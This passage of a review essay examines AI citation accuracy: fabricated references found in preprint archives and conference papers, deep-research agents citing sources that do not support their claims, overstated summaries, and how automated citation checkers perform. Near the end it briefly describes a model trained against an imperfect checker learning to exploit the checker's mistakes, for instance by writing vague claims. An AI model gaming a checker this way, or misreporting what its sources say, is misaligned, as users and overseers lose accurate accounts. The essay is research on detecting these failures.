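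"Authority bias" describes this result poorly, because a model that deferred to citations should have accepted more true claims. The three models with the largest increases in errors on true claims also made fewer errors on false ones. They seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, which may have been partly reasonable, since half the citations came from a different field from the claim. Three other models made more errors on both kinds of claim, and the seventh showed no significant change on false ones. Fake references therefore affect AI judgements, but the direction of the effect depends on the model.

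Neither experiment had a judge choose between two otherwise identical answers, one with real references and the other with well-formed but invented ones. That comparison would show most directly whether an AI judge rewards fabrication.

### From preferences to training

Reward models learn from choices like these, so any of these preferences could influence training, but it is much harder to show that one has. Search Arena's votes cannot explain why the models on the site cited as they did, because Miroyan and colleagues gave developers no early access to the data. Miroyan and colleagues do suggest that others could use the data to train reward models, and a model trained on the raw votes might well learn to favour long reference lists, even when they include irrelevant references.

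Training a model with an AI judge would not necessarily make it repeat citations more. One of Hou and colleagues' four judges, Skywork-Critic, had been trained specifically as a reward model. With citation diversity held constant, an extra standard deviation in the number of citations was associated with a 12.8-percentage-point lower chance of Skywork-Critic choosing an answer. A developer who used it for training might therefore get a model that repeats its citations less. Naboulsi's surface-feature scorer showed the opposite pattern, but nobody trained a model with it.

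Wen and colleagues trained a model on users' votes but did not isolate the effect of citations. None of these studies varied the weight a reward model gave to the number of citations and then measured how a model trained with it cited sources.

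## Audits of AI citations in published papers and deployed systems

A reference that satisfies readers and raters may still name a work that does not exist. Searching scholarly databases will often expose it, so auditors can count the fabricated references that authors, reviewers and editors all missed. They have found a steep rise in such references since 2023, although their estimates of its size differ widely. Other auditors have checked whether the real sources that AI systems cite support the claims.

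### Fabricated references in four archives

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and the Social Science Research Network, or SSRN) and from a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

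They first searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarly work and found 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that did not look like academic references and helped repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a title if there was a matching record or if several papers had cited a work of that name. The invented article in Elsevier's author guidelines would probably have passed as real under that rule.

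Some real references also fail to match because of formatting faults or gaps in the databases. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the ordinary error rate and attributed only the later excess to language models. For example, if 1% of references had no match in a typical month before 2023 and 1.4% had none in a later month, the method would estimate that 0.4% were fabricated, without identifying which ones.

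By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. Zhao and colleagues estimated that there were 146,932 fabricated references in the four archives in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August total came from PubMed Central, where they appear to have scaled up their sample result.

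They call the estimate conservative because they counted only titles that seem not to exist and left out misspellings and wrong details. But it could be too high, since it depends on ordinary mismatches having stayed at their old rate. If changes in the databases or in what people cite had raised the mismatch rate in PubMed Central by 0.1 percentage points, more than a third of the excess there would have nothing to do with AI. Such changes are unlikely to explain most of the rise, because the excess within arXiv was larger in subfields and individual papers whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (the correlation across subfields was 0.44).

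Most of the fabricated references were scattered thinly among real ones. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This makes spot checks less useful. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

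Authors who cited nonexistent works tended to be less experienced. The last-named authors on their papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 in arXiv, and 27% fewer in PubMed Central, than those on similar papers. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of citations to nonexistent works. New researchers may use AI more, and they know fewer of the works in their field, so an unfamiliar title is less likely to make them suspicious.

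Journals did not remove most of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and report that 85.3% of the references they counted as fabricated were still there. Some of those may have been real works missing from the databases, which an editor would have had no reason to remove.

### Why another audit counted far fewer

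In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) audited almost 2.5 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. They found 4,046 fabricated references, out of 97.1 million, in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277.

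The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found about 51 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 converts to about 1,400 per 10,000 papers, using their sample's average of 51 references per paper.

Most of the gap probably comes from a rule about which references to check. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PMID, the number PubMed assigns to each article it indexes, and excluded the 23% without one. A work that does not exist has no PMID, so they could detect a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's number. They describe the excluded references as mostly websites, books and other works outside the index, but an invented article with no number would also have been excluded.

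Their later steps were cautious too. Software and a language model discarded apparent formatting faults, and a reference that turned up in any of four databases counted as an error, not a fabrication. Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries, and Topaz and colleagues estimated from the results that 91% of the references they called fabricated really were. They did not estimate how many fabricated references they had missed, so their count of 4,046 is a lower bound, made up of mostly sound individual cases. The estimate by Zhao and colleagues covers many more references but cannot be used to identify individual cases.

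The two audits agree much more closely on the trend, since both found a steep rise in 2024. AI is the most likely main cause, but perhaps not the only one. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), Topaz and colleagues thought that other contributors might have been changes in journal indexing and more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. CIDRAP's figures imply that 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one surgical paper, 60% of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists as authors.

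### Conference papers

Fabricated references also appear in papers at computer science conferences. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, built a program called RefChecker that looks up references in several databases and searches the web for those it cannot resolve. They found that about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and at USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two probably fabricated references. Their definition of a fabricated reference is broader than the one used so far, because it includes real works with substantially wrong author lists.

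Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three series of conferences on language technology. They selected references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences and compared each title with titles in databases, using the score

1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|),

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and |s₁| and |s₂| are their lengths. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, they went on to check the reference by hand. They found fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the latest conference, EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers had one. Since they ignored references to most other journals and conferences, the true figures are probably higher.

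The manual check found a fabricated reference in only 123 of the 2,256 papers in which the software had flagged a single reference. Many of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF or from the strict matching threshold. The software was far more reliable when it flagged several references in one paper, because several false flags rarely occur together. Of the 28 papers with four flagged references, 17 contained a fabrication.

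*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors? (2026)* shows how badly an audit can go wrong without this step. In a set of survey papers about AI, an automated process failed to verify 939 of 5,514 citations (17%). The study attributed 78.5% of these failures to text extraction errors and 16.4% to broken links. The remaining 5.1%, less than 1% of all the citations, had no close match in the databases. *Testing Our Foundations (2026)*, an audit of computing education research, similarly found that most suspicious references were real works with mismatched details or ordinary irregularities. It confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers.

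### An AI error and a missed check

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him for a work he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*. If a language model produced the reference, it made the first error, but the reference reached print only because nobody involved in the paper looked it up.

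Every fabricated reference in a published paper involves a missed check of this kind, so audits of papers cannot measure how often AI systems fabricate references or how careless authors are. Suppose that a is the share of references that come from an AI system, f is the share of those that are fabricated, and m is the share of fabrications that people fail to remove. The rate in published papers is then

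a × f × m.

A fabrication rate of 0.3% among published references could arise if AI supplied 1% of references, fabricated 30% of those, and nobody caught any. It could also arise if AI supplied 10%, fabricated 30% of those, and people caught nine out of ten fabrications. The published rate can rise even while models improve if people use them for more of their references, so the continued rise that Zhao and colleagues found through August 2025 is not evidence that newer models fabricate more.

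It may be impossible to tell from a single fabricated reference whether the author used AI. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper on attacks against language models, which at least two published papers had cited. An author could have copied that entry by hand or imported it through reference-management software. Sakai and colleagues also traced one wrong arXiv number through hundreds of later citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury had inferred from repeated misprints that authors copy references without checking them, and the habit remains common. Aaron Tay, a university librarian, cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

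Fabricated database entries also weaken the simplest check, searching for a work's title, because a careful author may find a record of a work that nobody wrote. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied in Google Scholar since 2024.

### Whether real sources support AI answers

Auditors of AI assistants examine answers before anyone has edited them, so their results don't depend on whether a person failed to catch an error. They can also test for citations that don't support the claims attached to them, which the audits of published papers did not try to count.

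*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assessed 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models' answers to 800 medical questions. Even with web search, GPT-4o's sources did not support about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements occurred at random, 83% of answers with five statements would contain at least one. The observed share is lower, which suggests that many answers were very short or that unsupported statements cluster in certain answers.

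Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested more recent models as research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave 14 models 130 research questions. For each citation, software tested whether the link worked, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim. These were the results for five of the models:

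| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Only one of 2,159 links from GPT-5.4 failed, and nearly all of the linked pages were relevant, but only about half supported the claim they were cited for. A reader therefore learns almost nothing about the model's accuracy from a working link, and little more from a relevant page. A search tool finds relevant pages whether or not the model reports them correctly.

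The last column probably exaggerates the problem. The judge failed claims whose support was uncertain or missing, as well as claims the page contradicted. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may have belonged to only some of them. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it but did not report how often they agreed with it.

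Other audits report quite different figures. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)*, one test found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, while the best system on another test scored 65% for citation quality. Because the questions, models and scoring rules vary, none of these figures is a general error rate for AI. The audits all found that unsupported citations are frequent, even in capable systems, and much more frequent than dead links. Developers have since released stronger models, which may do better.

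Letting an agent search for longer made its citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on a model's tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though at least 92% of links still worked and at least 92% of pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that models lose track of which source contained what. A model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

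Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, found support for the first explanation by examining three open-source research systems, each made up of several AI agents. Some agents search and summarise, others write notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with what it had received to find where errors entered.

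Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, an agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. In about 31% of the orchestrator's errors, its material did not support the claim. In the rest, its material supported the claim, but it left out a citation, cited too few sources or relied on notes that had no citations. A reader would find all of these claims badly cited, though many may be true. The study used only 20 questions, and its automated judge matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

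Selective citation is much harder to audit. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) came closest in *DeepTRACE*, which asked AI systems 168 questions on disputed subjects, phrased to favour one side, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. They called an answer one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the suggested view. By this measure, 55% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode and 95% from Microsoft Copilot's "Think Deeper" mode were one-sided.

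This is weak evidence of cherry-picking. An answer counted as balanced if it contained a single opposing sentence, and on some questions a one-sided answer may be a fair account of the evidence. The researchers did not put the same leading questions to people, who might also have gone along with them. Their figures for individual products also need caution, because they give Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another. They also report that 58% of the citations from Perplexity's deep research mode were accurate, yet that its sources supported hardly any of its relevant statements. Both could be true only if most of the accurate citations were for statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question.

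### People and AI systems on the same task

Comparing these figures with the error rates for human papers doesn't show whether AI or people cite more accurately. Fabricated references make up well under 1% of references in most of the archives, while about 17% of citations in medical papers contain a quotation error, but the first figure counts works that don't exist and the second counts citations that misreport real works. The 50% rate of unsupported claims in AI reports isn't comparable with the 17% either, because human auditors judged the medical papers by different rules.

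A fair comparison gives AI systems and people the same sources and judges the results in the same way. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) did this for summaries of 100 medical articles. Experts had already summarised the articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for clinicians, and versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek then summarised the same ones.

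They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a finding sound broader. It can drop the numbers or limits ("the drug helps patients", when it helped 60% of those in the trial), move a result from the past to the present tense, or turn it into a recommendation. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that the human summaries had (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't necessarily mean 4.85 times as likely. If 40% of the human summaries had broad conclusions, for example, 76% of the AI summaries would. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in how often they contained broad conclusions.

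This is good evidence that these models overstated findings more often than specialists did on this task. It is weaker evidence for a comparison with scholars in general, who may write less carefully than specialists writing for a professional digest. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether a broader conclusion was justified, and a change of tense can be harmless. The result is directly relevant to unsupported citations, because someone who cites a trial based on an overbroad summary may claim more than the trial showed.

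Results also varied greatly by model. In a separate test on abstracts, the odds of a broad conclusion were about 39 times as high for LLaMA 3.3 as for the originals, while three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. The comparison with human summaries included no Claude model, so a different choice of systems could have produced a much smaller gap. The researchers tested the study's newest models in March 2025.

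### Output and the cost of checking

Scale matters because AI can produce citations faster than people can check them, systems that share a model may repeat the same errors, and a developer can change a system's behaviour for all its users at once.

If a person took five minutes to look up each of the 111 million references that Zhao and colleagues examined, the work would take about 9.25 million hours. That is a year's work for more than 5,000 people, at 1,800 hours each. At PubMed Central's fabrication rate of 0.27%, a person checking references at random would need about 31 hours on average to find one fabricated reference.

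Software reduces this work for fabricated references. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about $0.04 each. At that price, scanning 2.5 million papers would cost $100,000. People would still have to check the references that the software couldn't find. If those made up 1.54% of all references, the share Zhao and colleagues had left before their last step, checking them at five minutes each would take about 142,000 hours. That is a small fraction of the original total, and publishers and authors could share the work.

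Unsupported citations take far longer to check, because someone has to read the source. In Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit, reports from GPT-5's deep research mode averaged 142 statements and 1.4 citations per statement, or about 200 citations per report. At five minutes per citation, checking one report would take over 16 hours. A user who wanted a quick answer is unlikely to do this.

The long record of quotation errors suggests that checking did not keep pace with human writing either. But writing a reference by hand took time, which limited how many bad ones a careless author could produce. Zhao and colleagues found that authors who cited nonexistent works used to publish much less than their peers but had almost caught up by 2025. This fits the idea that AI has loosened the limit for authors who check least. However, many of these authors were early in their careers and would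 have published more over time anyway.

### Errors that recur across answers

A second opinion may add little when AI systems make correlated errors. Suppose a reader asks three systems whether a study supports a claim, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together 0.8% of the time. If half of each system's errors come from a weakness all three share, that rises to about 10%, and their agreement will still look like confirmation to the reader.

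None of the audits described here measured how often two models make the same citation error, but their indirect evidence suggests that this depends on the kind of error. Fabricated references vary in their details, as in the surgical paper, so asking a second system for the same reference may expose them.

The fabricated references nevertheless tended to name prominent researchers. Real researchers named in fabricated arXiv references had on average 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Zhao and colleagues found a similar preference for prominent researchers among the real references in papers that also contained fabricated ones. If AI suggested many of those real references, it may be leading thousands of authors to cite the same well-known researchers, and searching for nonexistent titles would not reveal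 this. But less experienced authors may also choose famous names without AI.

Overstatement shows a clearer pattern across models. Six of the ten systems that Peters and Chin-Yee tested drew significantly broader conclusions than the original abstracts, and none drew significantly narrower ones. Averaging summaries from several systems would therefore not cancel the bias. Retesting the same model also made no significant difference to how often it overgeneralised.

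Human errors also recur, as with the copied misprints and the commentary that scholars cited for the opposite of its argument. These errors spread through reference lists, so an investigator can trace them from paper to paper. But two people who receive the same misleading account from an AI system may share no citation that would reveal where the account came from.

### One change for every user

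Citation errors can also be easier to reduce in a shared AI system than across a profession. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement in the accuracy of medical citations between 1984 and 2022, despite repeated audits. Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it extracts from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These two simple changes raised the share of properly supported claims by about five percentage points. If a developer adopted them, they would apply to every later report without users having to work differently.

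The improvement was small, though, and a change can also make results worse for everyone. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, the share of supported claims was 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 but 54% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and it was also lower for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5.2. Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generally overstated findings more than older ones. Instructing a model to avoid inaccuracies can also increase overstatement. With a plain request, DeepSeek drew broad conclusions from 46 of 100 medical abstracts, compared with 20 in the originals. When the researchers asked it to be accurate, the number rose to 87.

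Developers therefore have to measure the effect of each repair, and a user who found one version reliable cannot assume the next will be too. A repair also doesn't correct answers that people have already used. A fabricated reference in a published paper stays there until someone corrects it, and authors and databases can keep copying it after the model that produced it is retired.

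## Tests of checking methods on AI citations

Software can now do some of the checking that authors, reviewers and readers skip. A check should be accurate, use information from outside the answer, and be hard to pass without citing correctly, even for a system trained to pass it.

### Looking up the reference

The simplest check is to search for the cited work. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on this task. They made 2,500 fake references by altering real ones, for example by changing a word in the title, adding an author or changing the year. They also collected 467 faulty references from real manuscripts. A reference counted as fake if its title, authors, venue, year or link was wrong, so a "fake" could cite a work that exists.

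| Tool | Altered references: fakes caught | Altered references: real ones flagged | Real manuscripts: fakes caught | Real manuscripts: real ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in one of Shi and colleagues' two test sets, but nearly half of the 2,889 in the other. A tool's false-alarm rate in a test with artificial fakes is therefore a poor guide to its rate on real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues say that the two sets gave consistent results, which is true of how many fakes the commercial detector GPTZero caught. CiteAudit did best, but its developers also built the test, and they labelled the references with the help of a web-searching model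 much like part of their tool.

When fakes are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. If 1% of 10,000 references were fake, CiteAudit would catch about 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag about 510 real references. A person would have to check every flagged reference, and only about one in six would be fake.

Shi and colleagues also found that commercial chatbots did not reliably run a search when told to. A chatbot that confirms a reference from memory adds no outside information, however confident its answer. Databases also have gaps. In Naboulsi's first validation, automated database lookup agreed with hand labels for only 46% of citations.

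Access is a particular problem in law, where many court decisions are in commercial databases. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, put errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and had five models look for them. GPT-5, working as a multi-step agent, caught 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all the models had trouble with the subtler errors.

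Judging a reference by its text alone can reduce the number of database lookups. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models without search tools for references and compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three databases. Naser then trained a classifier to separate matched from unmatched references using features such as the number of authors and the year. It ranked a matched reference above an unmatched one 88% of the time. On models left out of its training, it averaged 83%, ranging from 67% to 92% across models.

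This result is less impressive than it looks, because the classifier may have partly learned the labelling rule. Naser's matching score gave weight to the authors and the year, so a reference with missing authors was more likely to count as unmatched. A model could also easily be trained to evade the classifier, because the most useful clues were short author lists and recent dates, and it can change both without citing anything real.

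Training a system against a good lookup would nearly eliminate fabricated references, leaving only those to nonexistent works that have acquired database entries. But a lookup doesn't check whether the cited works support the claims.

### Matching the quotation

Software can compare a quotation with its source almost without error if it has the right text. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses GPT-5-mini to pick out relevant sentences from a paper and then checks them against the paper's text. The software first looks for an identical sentence, then for one that contains the model's text or is contained in it, and finally for one with nearly the same words. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences failed all three tests, but the last test also accepts paraphrases. The software therefore replaces the model's text with the source's own sentence,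 which would restore a "not" that the model had dropped.

An accurate quotation can still mislead. Suppose that one of the herbal tea trials reports:

After eight weeks, blood pressure had fallen by 9 points in both the tea group and the group that drank hot water.

An AI system claims that the tea lowers blood pressure and quotes the first sentence. The reference passes a lookup because the trial exists, and the quotation passes a character-by-character match. A rater who saw only the quotation would probably approve it, as would a reward model like GopherCite's, even though the next sentence removes the reason for crediting the tea.

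A checker that reads one more sentence catches this, but automated checkers often search the source for sentences that resemble the claim instead of reading it in order, and the sentence about hot water mentions neither tea nor blood pressure. When He and colleagues used a conventional search based partly on shared words, it retrieved only 38% of the sentences that human annotators had marked as relevant. Including the sentences on either side of every quotation would be an easy precaution, but it would not help if the comparison with hot water appeared only in a table six pages later.

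Training a model to pass a quotation-matching check produces exact quotations, which are useful because readers can search for them. It does not reward the model for choosing representative ones.

### Checking whether the source supports the claim

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires comparing the claim with the source's meaning. At the Peer Review Congress, a conference on research publishing, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu reported one of the larger attempts to do this, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*. They tried two methods between November 2024 and January 2025. The first gave a language model the citing paragraph and the whole cited article. The second extracted the citing sentence, searched the cited article for the five most relevant sentences, and asked the model to judge the citation from those.

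The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, judged 69% of citations correctly with either method. It caught 55 of the 220 erroneous citations in the test when given the whole article, and 113 (51%) when given the five sentences. Since overall accuracy was the same, the 58 extra catches must have come with about 58 extra false alarms.

The team then ran the second method on 2,898 citations to 100 highly cited biomedical articles, and it flagged 981 of them (34%). They conclude that this confirms a high rate of quotation errors. It would do so only if we knew the false-alarm rate, which they did not report. If c is the share of errors the method catches and f is the share of accurate citations it wrongly flags, the true error rate is

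(flagged share − f) / (c − f).

If the method caught 51% of the wrong citations, a false-alarm rate of 10% would imply that 58% of the citations were wrong, while a rate of 30% would imply 18%. We can roughly estimate the false-alarm rate from the validation dataset, where 39% of citations were wrong. If the test portion had the same share, it contained about 560 citations, and the method wrongly flagged about 20% of the accurate ones. The true error rate among the new citations would then be about 44%. That is far above the 17% found in audits of medical papers, so the method probably had a higher false-alarm rate on the new citations, or the dataset used a stricter definition of error than the audits did.

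The dataset's definition of a citation error was broad. *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications* (Sarol, Ming and colleagues, 2024) describes how five annotators built the dataset from 3,063 citations. In more than a third of the errors, it was unclear which finding the author was citing, often because several references shared one bracket. Excluding these errors and indirect citations lowers the error rate from 39% to 23%. The annotators also found the task hard. Their agreement on whether a citation was accurate was only 0.31 out of a possible 1, so some of the software's "mistakes" may be defensible judgements.

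He and colleagues ran a more recent test on 1,444 citations in information science, and their three annotators agreed much more (0.75). They argue that checkers often fail because a citing sentence says more than the source is meant to support. For example, their system would rewrite "High blood pressure is common, so cheap remedies matter, and one tea lowered it [12]" as something like "The study found that the tea lowered blood pressure" before searching the source.

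The 18 classifiers that He and colleagues compared had to label each citation accurate, a minor error or a major error. Each classifier's score was its F1 averaged across the three labels, where 1 would be perfect. Rewriting the claim raised the average score from 0.44 to 0.56 for smaller models trained on the task and from 0.47 to 0.56 for general language models. The best score was 0.69. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose each classifier's best set-up using its results on the test set, which had only 144 citations.

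Better searching alone will not close the gap. Even when people rewrote the claims and chose the evidence, the general models averaged only 0.57. But checking cost only about 1.2 cents per citation, so screening a research report with 200 citations would cost $2.40, while a person would need more than 16 hours to do it. He et al. recommend using the system to choose which citations a person should read, which is a suitable use given its accuracy.

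A checker also needs access to the source. In *RefVerifier*, Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026) found an open full text for 57.6% of references. Their tool located the relevant evidence 98% of the time in abstracts but 68% of the time in complete papers. If the 57.6% and 68% rates held for the same manuscript, the tool would locate the relevant evidence in the full text for about 39% of the manuscript's references.

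### When checkers disagree

Some legal tests give higher scores. *GANDR* (2026) reports that its checker caught 87.5% of the claims that two legally trained annotators questioned, and that 80.2% of its flags were right. But the test left out claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. It also used equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four verdicts. Ordinary text has a larger share of sound claims, so more of the checker's flags would be false there. The annotators were collaborators on the project. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which covers Chinese legal reports, found agreement of 0.82 between an AI judge and an expert on whether sources existed, were accurately reported and applied to the case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), by contrast, found that leading models mistook a source on the right subject for one that supported the claim.

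AI judges can also be too lenient or too strict. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers agreed with an AI judge 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim. When they disagreed about whether a claim was fully supported, the judge was more lenient in 85% of cases. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found the reverse for GPT-5.2, which missed only one of the 46 claims that one annotator judged unsupported but flagged 12 claims that another annotator accepted.

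In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same AI answers. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker. The checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but among three of them, agreement on which to flag was only 0.27 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 means identical flags.

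In their test on 208 claims with human labels, AttrScore, a small specialised model, caught 54% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 10% of supported ones. GPT-4o caught 92% of unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 54% of supported ones. If those rates held for 1,000 citations of which 170 were unsupported, AttrScore would catch 92 with 83 false alarms, and GPT-4o would catch 156 with 448 false alarms. An editor with little time might reasonably prefer AttrScore, even though it misses more unsupported citations.

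Goo and colleagues argue that a majority vote among checkers would not fix this, because the result would still depend on how strict each checker was. They propose using known errors to set the threshold instead. Suppose an auditor has 99 citations that people have found to be unsupported, and the checker scores each one for how well supported it looks. The auditor then flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th lowest of these 99 scores. A new unsupported citation has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, whatever the distribution of scores.

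This guarantee requires the new errors to be of the same kind as the 99 old ones, and training can change that. If a developer rewards answers that the checker scores highly, the unsupported citations that remain will tend to score higher than the old ones, and more than 10% will pass the check. The auditor would need fresh examples from the newly trained system.

Support checking uses outside information, since it consults the source. But a model trained against an imperfect checker can pass by exploiting the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts sources because they are on the right subject, the model may learn to find such sources whether or not they support the claim. It may also learn to write claims so vague that almost any source supports them. A developer should therefore audit the system with a different checker from the one used in training, and have people read some of the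 sources in full.

### Searching for omitted evidence

None of these checks can detect selective citation, so the checker has to search for what the answer left out. For the tea, the checker could search trial registers and databases for every trial of the herb, without the word "benefit" in the query, and compare the results with the three trials cited.

None of the benchmarks described here measures how well software finds unfavourable studies that a reference list omits. Such a benchmark would not be hard to build. Researchers could take a thorough systematic review, remove the unfavourable studies from its reference list, and count how many a checker recovers.

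A second AI system may also overlook the same studies as the first. All ten models in Naser's audit favoured prominent work. The works they cited had a median of several hundred citations or more, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields concerned. The models also favoured open-access papers, which made up 77% to 92% of their confirmed references but only about half of the literature. A preference for prominent work would tend to leave out the critical papers in Greenberg's study of muscle disease research, which hardly anyone had cited. A systematic database search, with inclusion rules set in advance, depends less on a study's prominence.

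This check should remain reliable when a model is trained against it, if the search is independent. The model would have to include the contrary studies or give a reason for leaving them out, which is what readers want. The drawback is that the checker has to redo part of the research.

### How many citations to check

Nobody can read every source that an AI system cites, but a random sample can estimate how often it goes wrong. If a share p of citations is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in n checks is

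1 − (1 − p)^n.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, a checker must check at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) citations, where p is the error rate. At the 17% error rate found in medical papers, 17 checks are enough. At 1% it takes 299, and at 0.1% it takes 2,995. Someone who checks 299 citations and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but can't be sure about any particular citation.

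The calculation assumes that the checker recognises every error. A checker that catches 51% of errors, as Gemini did, would need 33 checks instead of 17 at the 17% rate. The calculation also assumes a large supply of citations. A reviewer would have to look up 38 of a paper's 40 references to have a 95% chance of finding the only fabricated one.

The citations checked have to be a random sample. Checking only the ones that look suspicious may find more errors, but it can't provide an error rate, and it works badly when the wrong citations look as good as the right ones.

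Errors must also be independent, which AI errors often aren't. A system might get every citation wrong on one topic in a hundred and none wrong elsewhere, for an overall error rate of 1%. An auditor who checks 299 citations on a single randomly chosen topic has only a 1% chance of seeing an error, but one who checks a citation from each of 299 randomly chosen topics has a 95% chance.

In less extreme cases, a sample of n citations taken in groups of m from the same answer is worth about

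n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent checks, where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With a correlation of 0.5, ten citations from each of 30 answers are worth about 55 checks, not 300. So an audit should spread its sample over many topics and kinds of prompt, including leading questions, requests for long reports and requests for a fixed number of sources, which can raise fabrication sharply.

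Random sampling is hard to train against if a person then reads the sources, because no one can predict which citations will be checked. A fixed set of test questions loses this advantage once developers know the questions. An old sample is also weak evidence about a new version of the model.

### Asking again and comparing models

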